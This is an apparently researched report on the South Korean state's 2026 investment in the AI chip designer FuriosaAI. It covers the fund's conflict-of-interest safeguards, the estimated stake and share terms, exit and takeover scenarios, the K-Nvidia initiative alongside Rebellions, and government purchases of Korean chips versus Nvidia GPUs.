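In April 2026 the FSC also acknowledged that KDB and the large financial groups found most of the candidates for direct investment, and that they tended to judge a company by its finances more than its technology. It planned a new body, with venture capital firms, private equity firms and ministries, to look for candidates elsewhere. FuriosaAI had very little revenue, so it is hardly an example of a bias towards strong finances. But KDB already knew the company, and promising companies without such a connection may have had a harder time reaching the committee.

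### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

The two deliberation committees are a safeguard because the secretariat that prepares a deal does not approve it. If the government kept to its 2025 proposal, several different bodies nominate the members, which is another safeguard. An obvious addition would be a rule that KDB's nominee abstains whenever the bank already owns shares in the company. In its launch announcement, the FSC promised "professional, fair, and transparent" decisions but did not describe such a rule.

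Lawmakers questioned these arrangements on October 8, 2026, three weeks before FuriosaAI announced the closing. At the National Assembly's annual audit of the FSC and KDB, they pointed out that the fund management committee had approved all 30 proposals put before it. They also alleged that some members had direct interests in companies that received investments, and that the fund had favoured FuriosaAI and Upstage, a Korean developer of AI models. Lee answered that the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and that he would take more care over how it used its money, according to 박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란···이억원 "자금 운용 더 신경 쓸 것"*. 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*, reports criticism that the review merely ratified decisions already made.

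The committee's approval of all 30 proposals does not show whether it is an effective check. Companies, ministries and local governments had proposed more than 100 projects, worth about 153 trillion won, by the time the programme began, so most of the selection must happen before proposals reach the committee. The secretariat could be holding back weak proposals. In that case, though, the important decisions are made inside KDB, so its financial interest in a company like FuriosaAI matters more, and the committee adds little protection if it approves everything it receives.

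In July the government promised to make the fund's decisions as objective and transparent as those of the National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund. It planned to create two committees in September 2026, one to manage risk and one to monitor investments after the fund had made them. That was four months after the vote on FuriosaAI, so only the monitoring committee could still make much difference to this investment.

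## What does the state own, and how could it gain or lose?

The National Growth Fund owns roughly 9.7% of FuriosaAI, and the three state bodies together bought about 11% in the Series D round. These are estimates, because neither FuriosaAI nor the fund has published a percentage. KEXIM holds redeemable convertible preferred shares (RCPS), which carry a right to repayment, and the fund almost certainly holds the same type. But Korean law lets a company repay such shares only out of profits, and FuriosaAI still makes losses.

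### The size of the stake

The fund's stake is its 370 billion won divided by the post-money valuation of 3.8 trillion won, or 9.7%. By the same calculation, the state banks and their affiliates bought 5.1% of FuriosaAI for 51 billion won in July 2025, and the new Series D shares have since diluted that stake to about 4%.

| Holder | Purchase | Estimated stake after the round |
|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 370 billion won, 2026 | 9.7% |
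| KDB | 30 billion won, 2026 | 0.8% |
| KEXIM | 20 billion won, 2026 | 0.5% |
| KDB | 30 billion won, 2025 | 2.4% |
| Industrial Bank of Korea and affiliates | 21 billion won, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Total | 471 billion won | about 15% |

The total assumes that the banks have sold nothing and that FuriosaAI issued no other shares between the two rounds. It leaves out KDB Capital and whatever KDB bought before 2025, so the state's real share is probably somewhat higher. Four institutions hold these shares, but about 13 of the 15 percentage points belong to KDB or to a fund it manages.

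Employee stock options could reduce the percentages. If the 3.8 trillion won valuation excludes options equal to 5% of the existing shares, the fund's stake would fall to 9.3% once employees exercised them. Leaving options aside, the stake would fall to 7.8% if another funding round sold new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company.

### Which shares the fund holds

Unlike KEXIM, the fund has not said what type of shares it holds, but FuriosaAI's legal notices indicate that they are almost certainly RCPS. A Korean company has to publish the terms when it issues new shares to selected investors. In two notices from the summer and autumn, FuriosaAI (2026) offered up to 424,817 shares, all "Class 6" RCPS, at 1,699,449 won each, or up to 722 billion won in total.

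If investors bought all the Class 6 shares offered in the notices, only 98 billion of the round's 820 billion won went into anything else, so the fund must have spent at least 272 billion of its 370 billion won on Class 6 shares. The notices give maximum amounts, so actual sales may have been lower, but the fund could have avoided Class 6 only if at least 272 billion won of the offer went unsold. That is unlikely, because FuriosaAI revised the larger notice for the fifth time on October 1, when it must have known fairly well how much it would sell.

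The fund buys different kinds of shares in different companies. In August 2026 it agreed to buy 150 billion won of convertible preferred shares in Wonik Robotics, which is building a factory for robot hands (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다*). Such shares carry no right to repayment, so on paper the fund got better protection at FuriosaAI than at Wonik.

The notices also narrow down when the fund paid. The larger one, for 686 billion won, has nine payment dates between July 27 and October 30. The fund therefore almost certainly paid most of its money at least two months after the committee's approval in May. Investors paid the same share price on every date, so those who paid in late October had three more months to watch the company than those who paid in July.

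### How the shares work

The holder profits by converting each preferred share into ordinary shares, usually one for one, and then gaining from any further rise in the company's value. Some contracts contain a "refixing" clause, which gives the holder more ordinary shares per preferred share if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Suppose FuriosaAI sold new shares at about 850,000 won, half the Series D price. With full refixing, the fund could convert each of its shares into two ordinary shares, diluting the other shareholders. Asia Business Daily's *WiFarm, First KOSDAQ Listed Company to Issue Capital-Type RCPS to Institutional Investors* described an RCPS contract without refixing as favourable to the company. FuriosaAI has not disclosed whether its contract has such a clause.

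Redemption is the right to ask for the money back, often with interest, during a period set in the contract. Article 345 of South Korea's Commercial Act requires the company to pay for this out of profits. The available profit is the company's net assets minus its stated capital and legal reserves. The money investors paid for their shares is part of the capital and reserves, so the company cannot simply return it. In June, as 최 reported, the KB Securities analyst Tae Yoon-seon noted that FuriosaAI was still making losses. A company with continuing losses would normally have no profits to pay for a redemption.

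Shareholders can get around this limit by voting to release reserves that exceed one and a half times the stated capital. Each FuriosaAI share has a face value of 100 won, and only the face value counts as stated capital. The 722 billion won of Class 6 shares would therefore add about 42 million won to stated capital and nearly all the rest to reserves. Once the company had covered its accumulated losses, a shareholder vote could make much of what remained available for repayment. However, the other shareholders would have to support this, and the company would need to have the cash on hand, which it plans to spend on chips and software.

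If the company closes down and sells its assets, preferred shareholders also usually receive their money after creditors are paid but before ordinary shareholders get anything. The exact order among shareholders depends on the company's articles. The name "Class 6" suggests that FuriosaAI has several older classes, and the company has not disclosed how they rank against the new one.

Many of the terms that matter most are in private contracts. For FuriosaAI, the redemption date, interest rate and dividend are all undisclosed. Samil PwC's *2025년 재무제표에 대한 중점심사 회계이슈 사전예고* (2025) summarised a warning from the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects Korean companies' accounts, that it planned to look closely at investor agreements, including early-redemption rights attached to preferred shares, because they were becoming more varied and complex.

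### What the fund could get back

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the fund keeps its 9.7% stake without dilution from new shares, and that a repayment right would return the 370 billion won the fund paid, without interest.

| Value of FuriosaAI when the fund exits | If the fund converts | If it can choose repayment instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 trillion won | 185 billion won | 370 billion won |
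| 3.8 trillion won | 370 billion won | 370 billion won |
| 7.6 trillion won | 740 billion won | 740 billion won |

The repayment right matters only if FuriosaAI is worth less than 3.8 trillion won. At 1.9 trillion won, it would save the fund 185 billion won if the company could pay. But if FuriosaAI had lost half its value, it would probably have sold fewer chips than planned and might well have neither the profits nor the cash to pay. It would need 820 billion won if every Series D investor asked for repayment at once. The 370 billion won in the top row is therefore best read as a maximum.

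Priority would help the fund more in a very bad outcome. Suppose FuriosaAI closed down with 410 billion won left after paying its creditors, and the Series D shares ranked ahead of all others. Series D holders would recover half of what they had paid, so the fund would get 185 billion won, compared with 40 billion as an ordinary shareholder. This priority might not apply if another company bought FuriosaAI, because a buyer normally pays each shareholder directly. The investors would need an agreement among themselves to divide the price in that order.

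If FuriosaAI's valuation doubled to 7.6 trillion won, the fund would make a profit of 370 billion won, enough to cover the complete loss of another investment of the same size. This is possible, since the existing business roughly tripled in value between July 2025 and October 2026. But 이데일리's *AI기업 두곳에 쏠린 첨단기금..몸값 더 오를까 의구심 고개* (2026) reported that by November, doubts were growing about whether the valuations of FuriosaAI and Rebellions, a competing Korean AI chip designer, could rise further.

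The table also leaves out interest on the bonds that financed the purchase. At 3%, two years of interest would cost about 22 billion won, so the stake would have to be worth 392 billion won for the state to break even. That requires a company value of just over 4 trillion won. Because KDB pays the interest, the fund could report that it had recovered its money at a company value of 3.8 trillion won, even though the state as a whole had lost money.

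### When could the fund sell?

The most obvious exit is a stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO). The expected date has slipped, although Financial News described the Series D round as a "pre-IPO" investment, which suggests a listing is close. In January 2026, FuriosaAI was considering 2027 at the earliest. By July it was looking at the second half of 2028, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다*.

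The delay is due to the gap between FuriosaAI's sales and its valuation. Its revenue in 2025 was 5.7 billion won, and 박 put its valuation at 3.4 trillion won in July, about 600 times as much. Stock market investors might not accept such a high valuation until they see substantial chip sales. Waiting gives FuriosaAI time to make those sales, but the state pays more interest and carries the risk for longer.

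Rebellions, another Korean AI chip company, will probably go public before FuriosaAI. It had revenue of 32 billion won in 2025 and a valuation of about 3 trillion won, and it hopes to list on KOSPI, the main Korean stock market, in the first half of 2027. If it does, its share price will show how public investors value a Korean AI chip company more than a year before FuriosaAI lists. A poor listing would make it harder for FuriosaAI to defend its valuation, even if its chips were selling well.

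A listing would probably also end the fund's right to repayment, because companies usually have investors convert their preferred shares into ordinary shares before going public. If FuriosaAI listed at a valuation of 1.9 trillion won, the fund's ordinary shares would be worth 185 billion won, unless a refixing clause gave it more shares.

FuriosaAI has not announced which market it would list on or disclosed any lock-up, a period after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell. Korean exchange rules restrict investors who bought new shares shortly before the company applied to list, but by late 2028 those rules would probably not apply to a 2026 purchase. The underwriters could still ask the fund to agree to a lock-up. Even without one, the fund would have to sell slowly, because selling nearly a tenth of the company at once would push the price down.

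### Could the state block a foreign takeover?

The fund's rights over a sale of FuriosaAI matter in practice, because Meta offered to buy the company in 2025. A large investor often negotiates a seat on the board, a veto over a sale of the company or the right to buy other shareholders' shares before an outsider can. FuriosaAI and the fund have disclosed no such terms. A veto would let the fund stop a takeover whatever the size of its stake.

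Without a special agreement, the fund has to rely on the Commercial Act. Shareholders with 3% can call a meeting and inspect the company's books, so the fund could at least monitor the company. Blocking a merger would be harder, because approval takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Opponents therefore need more than a third, and the state's 15% is less than half of that. This assumes that the preferred shares carry votes, as they usually do in Korean startups.

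The fund has more power within its own class of shares. If a merger would harm the holders of one class, the law requires that class to approve it in a separate vote, again by a two-thirds majority. If all the round's investors hold Class 6 shares, the fund has 45% of the class and can defeat any such vote alone. A buyer could avoid the vote by offering Class 6 holders terms that don't harm them, so this power protects the fund's money better than it protects Korean ownership.

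A foreign company could also buy shares from individual holders instead of merging with FuriosaAI. The fund could refuse to sell, but it could not stop the founder, employees and private investors from selling a majority. It could only keep the buyer from owning the whole company. Korean law lets a controlling shareholder force the others to sell once it holds 95%, which a buyer could not reach while the fund kept its 9.7%. That might discourage a company that wanted full control of FuriosaAI's engineers and designs.

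The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology gives the government stronger power over foreign takeovers than the fund's shares do, but only for technologies that the industry minister has listed as "national core technologies". If a company developed a listed technology with government research money, a foreign takeover needs the minister's approval. If it used only its own money, it must report the deal in advance, and the minister can forbid it on national security grounds. When announcing the investment, neither FuriosaAI nor the FSC said whether the company's chip designs are on the list. If they are not, the fund's shares may be the government's main protection against a foreign takeover, though an incomplete one.

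Using either power could cost the fund money. A foreign technology company may well be the highest bidder for FuriosaAI, as Meta seems to have been in 2025. The state would gain as a shareholder from accepting such an offer, but the sale would end the independent Korean chip company it invested to build. If the government rules out foreign buyers, the fund will depend more on a successful listing to get its money back.

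## How does the stake fit the plan for a Korean rival to Nvidia?

The National Growth Fund has backed two chip designers, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, since the government launched its "K-Nvidia" initiative to build South Korean competitors to Nvidia. Rebellions secured 250 billion won from the fund two months before the investment in FuriosaAI was approved. The government is therefore financing two direct competitors, although Rebellions' chief executive describes government policy as choosing a single champion.

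### The K-Nvidia initiative

The Ministry of Science and ICT devised the K-Nvidia initiative. In December 2025 it published a strategy for the AI chip industry and proposed K-Nvidia to the FSC as part of it. The FSC then made K-Nvidia one of the National Growth Fund's first seven "mega projects", according to Digital Today. The FSC and KDB, not the ministry, control the money.

On March 17, 2026, the ministry and the Financial Services Commission (FSC) presented the initiative in Seoul to the heads of five Korean chip designers: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, DeepX, HyperAccel and Mobilint. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'* reported that the government wanted to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and planned to invest 50 trillion won in AI and semiconductors over five years, including about 10 trillion in 2026. The FSC's chairman argued in *FSC and MSIT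 hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026) that AI needs "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return, because companies must keep upgrading their hardware.

The 50 trillion won is a third of the fund's original size, but chip designers will get only a small part of it. The total covers all of AI and semiconductors, and the figures from March do not include a separate amount for K-Nvidia. The fund's budget for direct investment across all industries was 15 trillion won. Its purchases of shares in Rebellions and FuriosaAI total 620 billion won, about 1.2% of the 50 trillion. Samsung Electronics' AI chip complex at Pyeongtaek, which the fund agreed to support in February, is a separate mega project.

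By one measure, South Korea has already reached the top three. *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*, a Fortune profile of Rebellions (Gordon, 2026), cites a Stanford University count of "notable" AI models that lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. No other country has more than a handful. South Korea is a distant third in models and much further behind in chip design. If the government wants a top-three position that includes hardware, companies like FuriosaAI matter more than another language model would.

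### Why the government wants domestic chips

The government argues mainly that the world depends on very few companies for AI chips. A dominant supplier can charge high prices or serve its largest customers first, and its home government can restrict exports. South Korean companies would be less exposed to these risks if they could buy a suitable chip at home. Even a somewhat worse chip could help them bargain with Nvidia, because they would have an alternative.

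FuriosaAI only partly solves this problem, because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, and a disruption there could stop FuriosaAI's supply as well as Nvidia's. Samsung makes Rebellions' chips and, as Gordon noted, Rebellions can also draw on memory from SK Hynix, another Korean company. If security of supply were the government's only aim, Rebellions would be the better investment.

Energy use is the other main argument. At the March meeting, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon called the power consumption and cost of GPUs critical limitations. Park Tae-wan, a senior ministry official, said the market was moving from general-purpose chips towards cheap ones that use little power. The ministry's strategy therefore focuses first on NPUs for inference, where a specialised chip has the best chance of beating a GPU on efficiency.

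This efficiency is worth much more to a data centre that cannot get enough power than to one that only wants to cut its electricity bill. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt around the clock. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,140 a year, or $5,700 over five years. A rival chip that did the same work with half the power would save $2,850 over those five years, less than a tenth of the purchase price (ignoring cooling). Nvidia could match that saving with a modest discount. But if the data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, halving the power per answer doubles the number of answers it can sell.

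Purchase price matters too. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Gordon that inference is "highly cost-sensitive". Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sunghyun, measures chips by tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) per second, per dollar, per watt. By that measure, a low-power chip can still lose to rivals if it costs too much, which is a risk for companies that produce in small volumes.

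The government also wants to correct an imbalance in the country's chip industry. South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, which store data, but it designs few of the chips that process data. Samil PwC's *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025) put the country's share of the global fabless industry at about 1%. Chip exports were heading for a record in 2025, but memory accounted for the growth, which widened the gap between memory and other chips.

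Success in memory does not transfer easily to processors. At a National Assembly debate on September 10, 2026, Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association said that memory chips follow common standards, so a well-made one finds buyers. An AI processor also needs software, models that run on it and customers willing to adapt their systems. Ahn called AI an "ecosystem business" rather than a chip business (권, 2026, *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*). This helps explain why South Korea is weak in chip design, and it is a reason to doubt that money alone will fix the weakness.

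### The investments in Rebellions and Upstage

Rebellions was the first company in which the National Growth Fund bought shares directly. The fund's management committee approved the 250 billion won investment on March 26, 2026, nine days after the K-Nvidia meeting. According to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*, the money was for mass production and next-generation chips. FuriosaAI later raised money for the same purposes.

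Rebellions announced the full 640 billion won round on March 31. KDB added 50 billion won of its own, and the Korean financial group Mirae Asset invested 300 billion, Lee reported in The Investor. Existing shareholders supplied the remaining 40 billion by using their right to buy new shares before outsiders, according to Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026).

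The fund's second direct investment went to Upstage, which develops large language models, the AI behind chatbots. On April 30 a committee approved a package of 560 billion won: 100 billion from the fund, 30 billion from KDB and 430 billion from Mirae Asset and other private investors. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* linked the decision to the top-three goal and to "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have AI it controls. FuriosaAI followed on May 28 as the third company.

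Upstage makes no chips, but it may help the companies that do. Ahn complained in September that South Korea's hardware and AI industries work separately, which makes it hard for Korean chips to find their first commercial users. A Korean model developer like Upstage could become such a user, although the announced terms don't require it to buy Korean chips. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) points out that all three companies supply underlying technology rather than consumer services.

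유 listed the three investments as 560 billion won for Upstage, 250 billion for Rebellions and 800 billion for FuriosaAI. The Upstage and FuriosaAI figures include private money but the Rebellions figure doesn't, which makes Rebellions look like a minor investment. The table below counts both chip deals the same way.

| | Rebellions | FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's approval | March 26, 2026 | May 28, 2026 |
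| Round announced as complete | March 31, 2026 | October 29, 2026 |
| National Growth Fund | 250 billion won | 370 billion won |
| Other state bodies | 50 billion won (KDB) | 50 billion won (KDB and KEXIM) |
| Public share of the round | 47% | 51% |
| Other investors | 340 billion won | 400 billion won |
| Total | 640 billion won | 820 billion won |
| Valuation | 3.4 trillion won | 3.8 trillion won |

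The valuation of Rebellions comes from an April report by 박. If that valuation includes the new money, the fund owns about 7.4% of Rebellions, compared with 9.7% of FuriosaAI. FuriosaAI's valuation is 12% higher than Rebellions' in won. In dollars the gap is twice as large, $2.9 billion against $2.3 billion, but much of the gap comes from the won's rise between March and October.

The fund agreed to value FuriosaAI more highly than Rebellions, although FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue was less than a fifth of Rebellions'. FuriosaAI earned that revenue before its RNGD chip entered volume production, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for the chip. Even so, the fund was paying mainly for expected sales rather than actual ones.

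Rebellions also raised private money faster, completing its round five days after the fund's approval, whereas FuriosaAI took five months. Mirae Asset accounts for most of that difference, because it alone supplied 88% of Rebellions' private money. FuriosaAI had to assemble a larger group of investors, but some were foreign, so its round is better evidence of interest from outside South Korea.

### One champion or several?

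Park, the head of Rebellions, told Gordon in November 2026 that government officials decided against having several players compete because AI takes "huge capital and huge talent". By his account, they said, "We need one champion." He said they asked Samsung and SK Hynix to help Rebellions, and asked the telecommunications companies SK Telecom and KT to become its customers.

The government's investments contradict Park's account. By the time the interview appeared, the National Growth Fund had put almost 50% more into FuriosaAI than into Rebellions. Park may have been describing an earlier policy, or what individual officials told him. He also has an obvious interest in the idea, since the champion would be his company.

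Rebellions made a similar argument in June 2024, when it announced a merger with Sapeon, a chip designer backed by SK Telecom. *Rebellions-Sapeon Korea merger to challenge Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (Jang, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which Rebellions and SK Telecom said that South Korea "needs a leading AI chip design company" to compete with Nvidia and Qualcomm. Rebellions and Sapeon completed the merger that year, reducing the country's large contenders from three to two.

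The economic case for going further rests on fixed costs. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million of them. If a design costs 200 billion won and one company sells 40,000 chips, it has to recover 5 million won of that cost per chip. If two companies each spend that much on a design and sell 20,000 chips each, they have to recover 10 million won per chip. Nvidia spreads its costs over far more chips than either, so splitting the Korean market worsens their existing disadvantage.

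Software adds to the duplication. 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목* reported that all five companies at the March meeting have developed their own compilers and programming tools. A customer who gets a model working well on a FuriosaAI chip must repeat some of that work for a Rebellions chip. A single company with one set of tools could put all its engineers to work on them, and customers would find them easier to adopt.

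FuriosaAI's chief executive, June Paik, accepts part of this reasoning. He told the National Assembly debate in September that AI chips need a lot of research and economies of scale. But he wanted to achieve that scale by installing Korean chips in large numbers and creating a market for them, which would increase each company's sales without reducing the number of companies. Whether this works depends largely on how many Korean chips the government and big companies buy.

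The government has acted as if it wants several companies, though no official has set out a detailed case for that. It invited five designers to the K-Nvidia meeting, where KDB's chairman, Park Sang-jin, promised bold investments in "promising AI semiconductor companies". ETNews' *[사설] AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026), an editorial in the trade newspaper, also supported more than one company. It treated Rebellions, FuriosaAI and DeepX as the country's three leading AI chip companies and argued that they should grow larger before listing, even if that takes longer.

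The best reason to back two companies is that nobody yet knows whose design will succeed. Suppose each has a 20% chance of becoming a serious competitor. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If both would fail for the same reason, such as a cheaper Nvidia chip, the second investment adds almost nothing to the chance of success. Rebellions and FuriosaAI fall somewhere in between. They have different chip designs, manufacturers and foreign partners, but both need demand for inference to grow and customers to accept a new supplier.

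A merger would also have drawbacks. The combined company would have to support two incompatible chips and compilers or abandon one of them, and FuriosaAI would risk losing engineers and time just as it increases production. Korean customers would have one fewer domestic supplier to bargain with, and the state would have no similar company to compare its investment with.

For now, backing both companies seems the better choice. Both have already paid for their current chips, so a merger could not recover that money, and sales over the next year or two should show which design customers prefer. The case for a merger will be stronger when the companies have to pay for their next generation of chips, especially if neither has won large orders by then. The fund could encourage a merger, but it owns less than a tenth of each company and could not force one.

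The government is also trying to reduce the duplication without a merger. In July 2026 the science ministry agreed with the American chipmaker AMD to test systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs. 권 explained that the aim is to make different companies' chips and software work together in one system, since each Korean company already has its own tools. The companies would have to decide how much technology to reveal to one another, and an industry source told 권 that they would not show everything.

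### Partnerships with Nvidia and AMD

Rebellions and FuriosaAI chose different American partners in November 2026. On November 4, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost, a Korean AI infrastructure startup, signed a memorandum of understanding with AMD, according to *"엔비디아냐 AMD냐"...기로에 선 K-반도체* (전, 2026). They intend to combine different kinds of chips using ROCm, AMD's open software for AI computing. On November 9, Rebellions and SK Telecom signed a memorandum with Nvidia to connect Rebellions' next chip to Nvidia's GPUs. They plan to use NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips exchange data with Nvidia's at high speed.

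The Rebellions system would divide inference into two stages. In prefill, a model processes the user's whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and rereads its weights from memory at each step, so memory speed matters more. 박 reported that Nvidia's GPUs would handle prefill and Rebellions' NPUs would handle decode. SK Telecom plans to test the system in its data centres and may use it for its own AI model.

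This arrangement doesn't fit well with the idea of a rival to Nvidia, because every such system that Rebellions sells would also contain Nvidia's GPUs. Park's answer, according to 박, is that South Korea doesn't need to make everything itself, as long as it is self-reliant in core technologies and controls its own data and infrastructure. That aim is reasonable but more modest than the name K-Nvidia suggests. Customers would buy fewer GPUs but would still depend on Nvidia for the rest and for the connection between the chips.

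Nvidia also has an alternative to Rebellions. It licensed technology from Groq in late 2025 and presented a Groq-based inference chip alongside its own new GPU in March 2026, as 권 reported. Rebellions therefore gains more from the partnership than Nvidia does. It gets access to standard data centre equipment and a well-known reference for foreign customers.

FuriosaAI's agreement with AMD keeps it further from Nvidia, which better fits the initiative's original purpose. But AMD is also American and sells GPUs for inference, so FuriosaAI would be relying on a competitor. An industry source told 전 that Korean chip designers were choosing between the two camps and that a large foreign company would influence them either way. Neither memorandum is an order for chips. FuriosaAI also still has contact with Nvidia, as it was one of 22 Korean startups at a forum that Nvidia and the science ministry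 co-hosted in November.

The state benefits from owning shares in both companies because they have different partners. Rebellions is better placed if data centres continue to standardise on Nvidia's equipment, while FuriosaAI is better placed if customers want to move away from it. A merged company would have to choose one partner or persuade two competitors to share it.

### Which companies could come next?

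DeepX, HyperAccel and Mobilint may also receive direct investments. In April 2026, 박 reported that the industry expected the fund to judge candidates mainly by their production capability, sales, customers and ability to attract private money.

| Company | Reported valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepX | about 730 billion won | 110 billion won funding round in May 2024 |
| HyperAccel | about 600 billion won | Figure under discussion for a planned round |
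| Mobilint | about 420 billion won | 70 billion won funding round in April 2026 |

Together, the three were worth about 1.75 trillion won on these figures, less than half of FuriosaAI's valuation in October. Buying a tenth of each would cost the fund about 175 billion won, less than half of what it paid for its FuriosaAI shares. DeepX's valuation is more than two years old, so the cost would probably be higher, but the fund could afford to support all three.

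DeepX has the strongest case on sales. One of its executives told the National Assembly debate that it had exported about $13 million (17.4 billion won) worth of products as of the first half of the year, roughly three times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. He said exporting is expensive for a small company because large foreign customers want quality guarantees lasting three to ten years, and a trial with one of them can cost hundreds of millions of won before it leads to a contract. HyperAccel is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Kim Joo-young, said making a prototype is very different from reliably supplying 10,000 units a month.

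Further investments would spread the state's risk but weaken the argument from economies of scale, because five companies would be paying for separate designs and software. The fund can also support smaller chip companies without choosing them itself, because the private managers in its indirect channel will invest in AI and semiconductors, among other industries, as 박 reported. The fund's committees can then concentrate on companies that need hundreds of billions of won.

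### The plan for 2027

On December 1, 2026, the FSC announced that the National Growth Fund would provide more than 10 trillion won to AI-related sectors in 2027. It had provided over 8 trillion won in 2026 by the end of November, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The announcement gave no separate amount for chips and described the money as support for the AI industry and related infrastructure, within a plan mostly about the use of AI by banks and other financial companies.

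The 10 trillion won is hardly an increase on the government's March promise of 50 trillion won over five years, which averaged 10 trillion a year. The fund's overall annual target is rising, so AI's share of the programme will fall from about a third to a quarter if AI receives only slightly more than 10 trillion. The comparison is rough because the March figure explicitly covered semiconductors and the December one did not.

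Chip designers received a small part of the 2026 money. The fund's own investments in Rebellions and FuriosaAI equal about 8% of the 8 trillion won, or 18% with the private money in their rounds included. In November the fund approved a 2.2 trillion won project to buy about 20,000 GPUs for Hyundai Motor Group, which is worth more than both rounds combined. The FSC could therefore reach its 2027 figure through data centres alone, without buying shares in another chip designer.

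## Does the government also buy Korean chips, or does it buy Nvidia's?

The government buys both, but it spends far more on Nvidia's. Its main purchase of Korean AI chips in 2026 is a 13.3 billion won project that includes 18 FuriosaAI servers. The science ministry's 2026 AI computing budget, which mostly pays for GPUs, is 2.08 trillion won, more than 150 times as much. In November the National Growth Fund also agreed to provide 1.2 trillion won to help a Hyundai company buy GPUs.

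### Trials of Korean chips

From 2023 to 2025, the science ministry ran an "AI chip farm" project, in which Korean cloud companies installed domestic NPUs and tested them on real services. FuriosaAI and Rebellions supplied the chips, according to *국산 클라우드-NPU 연합 생태계 본궤도…정부 육성정책 결실 맺나* (한, 2026). Naver Cloud worked with FuriosaAI on a translation and chatbot service for foreign workers.

The farm had a capacity of 19.95 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). One Nvidia B200, a GPU announced in 2024, delivers roughly 2 to 4.5 petaflops, depending on the numerical precision used, so on paper fewer than ten would match the whole farm. The project mattered more as practice, and people in the industry told 한 that it gave cloud companies the experience to sell access to Korean chips, as Samsung SDS now does with RNGD.

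The ministry also allocates NPUs to companies and researchers who apply for them. It tracks each chip through five stages, from choosing an AI model to running a service. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that Kim Woo-young, a lawmaker, obtained the figures and released them on October 1, 2026.

| Stage reached | Chips allocated in 2025 | Chips allocated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
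| Choosing or analysing a model | 49 | 92 |
| Converting the model to run on the chip | 89 | 13 |
| Optimising the model | 37 | none reported |
| Running a service | 26 | none reported |
| Total | 201 | 105 |

Only 13% of the 2025 chips had reached a working service after at least nine months with users. The 2026 chips have had less time, so their slower progress means little. The number of chips allocated also fell by almost half in a year when the government was promising to support domestic chips. 남 and 한 did not report how many of these chips came from FuriosaAI.

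### FuriosaAI's first large government order

In September 2026 the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that runs government computing projects, invited bids to build AI services for civil servants, running on Korean chips. The 180-day project costs 13.3 billion won and includes a chatbot for all government departments and at least five AI agents, which carry out office tasks in several steps, such as gathering material and drafting a document.

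The bidders were competing to install the system and build the services, because NIA had already chosen the chips. It had agreed on prices with both suppliers, as 한 (2026) reported in *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. The plan lists 18 FuriosaAI servers at 286 million won each and seven Rebellions servers at 700 million won each, though the numbers may still change. FuriosaAI would receive about 5.1 billion won and Rebellions 4.9 billion.

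FuriosaAI's part of the order is worth about 90% of its 2025 revenue, but it would take up less than 1% of the 20,000 RNGD chips planned for 2026. This assumes that each server holds eight chips, as FuriosaAI's standard model does, for a total of 144. The National Growth Fund's investment in FuriosaAI is about 70 times as large as this order.

The order's main value may be the evidence it produces. NIA plans to compare the NPUs with GPUs on performance, reliability and cost in daily government work, and to use the results to decide where to install more NPUs. Foreign customers want to see a chip in large-scale use before they buy it, and the Korean designers have few such deployments to show them.

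More public demand may follow. In November 2026, a presidential committee on AI strategy met seven Korean chip designers, including FuriosaAI, in Gwangju. 이 (2026), in *국산 NPU 7개사 만난 국가AI전략위…"실증부터 판로까지 지원"*, reported that the science ministry and a local agency were planning a computing centre that would use only NPUs. A separate centre would test the chips' performance. The companies asked the government to find them more customers because they still struggled to get their chips tested in real services and win first orders.

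### The National AI Computing Center

In early 2025, the science ministry opened the first tender for the National AI Computing Center, the government's biggest AI data centre. It required Korean chips to make up half of the centre's AI chips by 2030. No company bid, even after the ministry extended the process. The ministry dropped the requirement before a new tender in September 2025, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS then submitted the only bid.

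This history is weak evidence against a domestic-chip quota, because the ministry changed other unpopular terms at the same time. It gave up a majority public stake in the operating company and public investors' right to make private investors buy them out. At the groundbreaking in August 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon recalled that people had worried about low profits when the ministry first advertised the project. Even so, a bidder worried about profits would hardly have welcomed an obligation to fill half the centre with chips that few customers had used.

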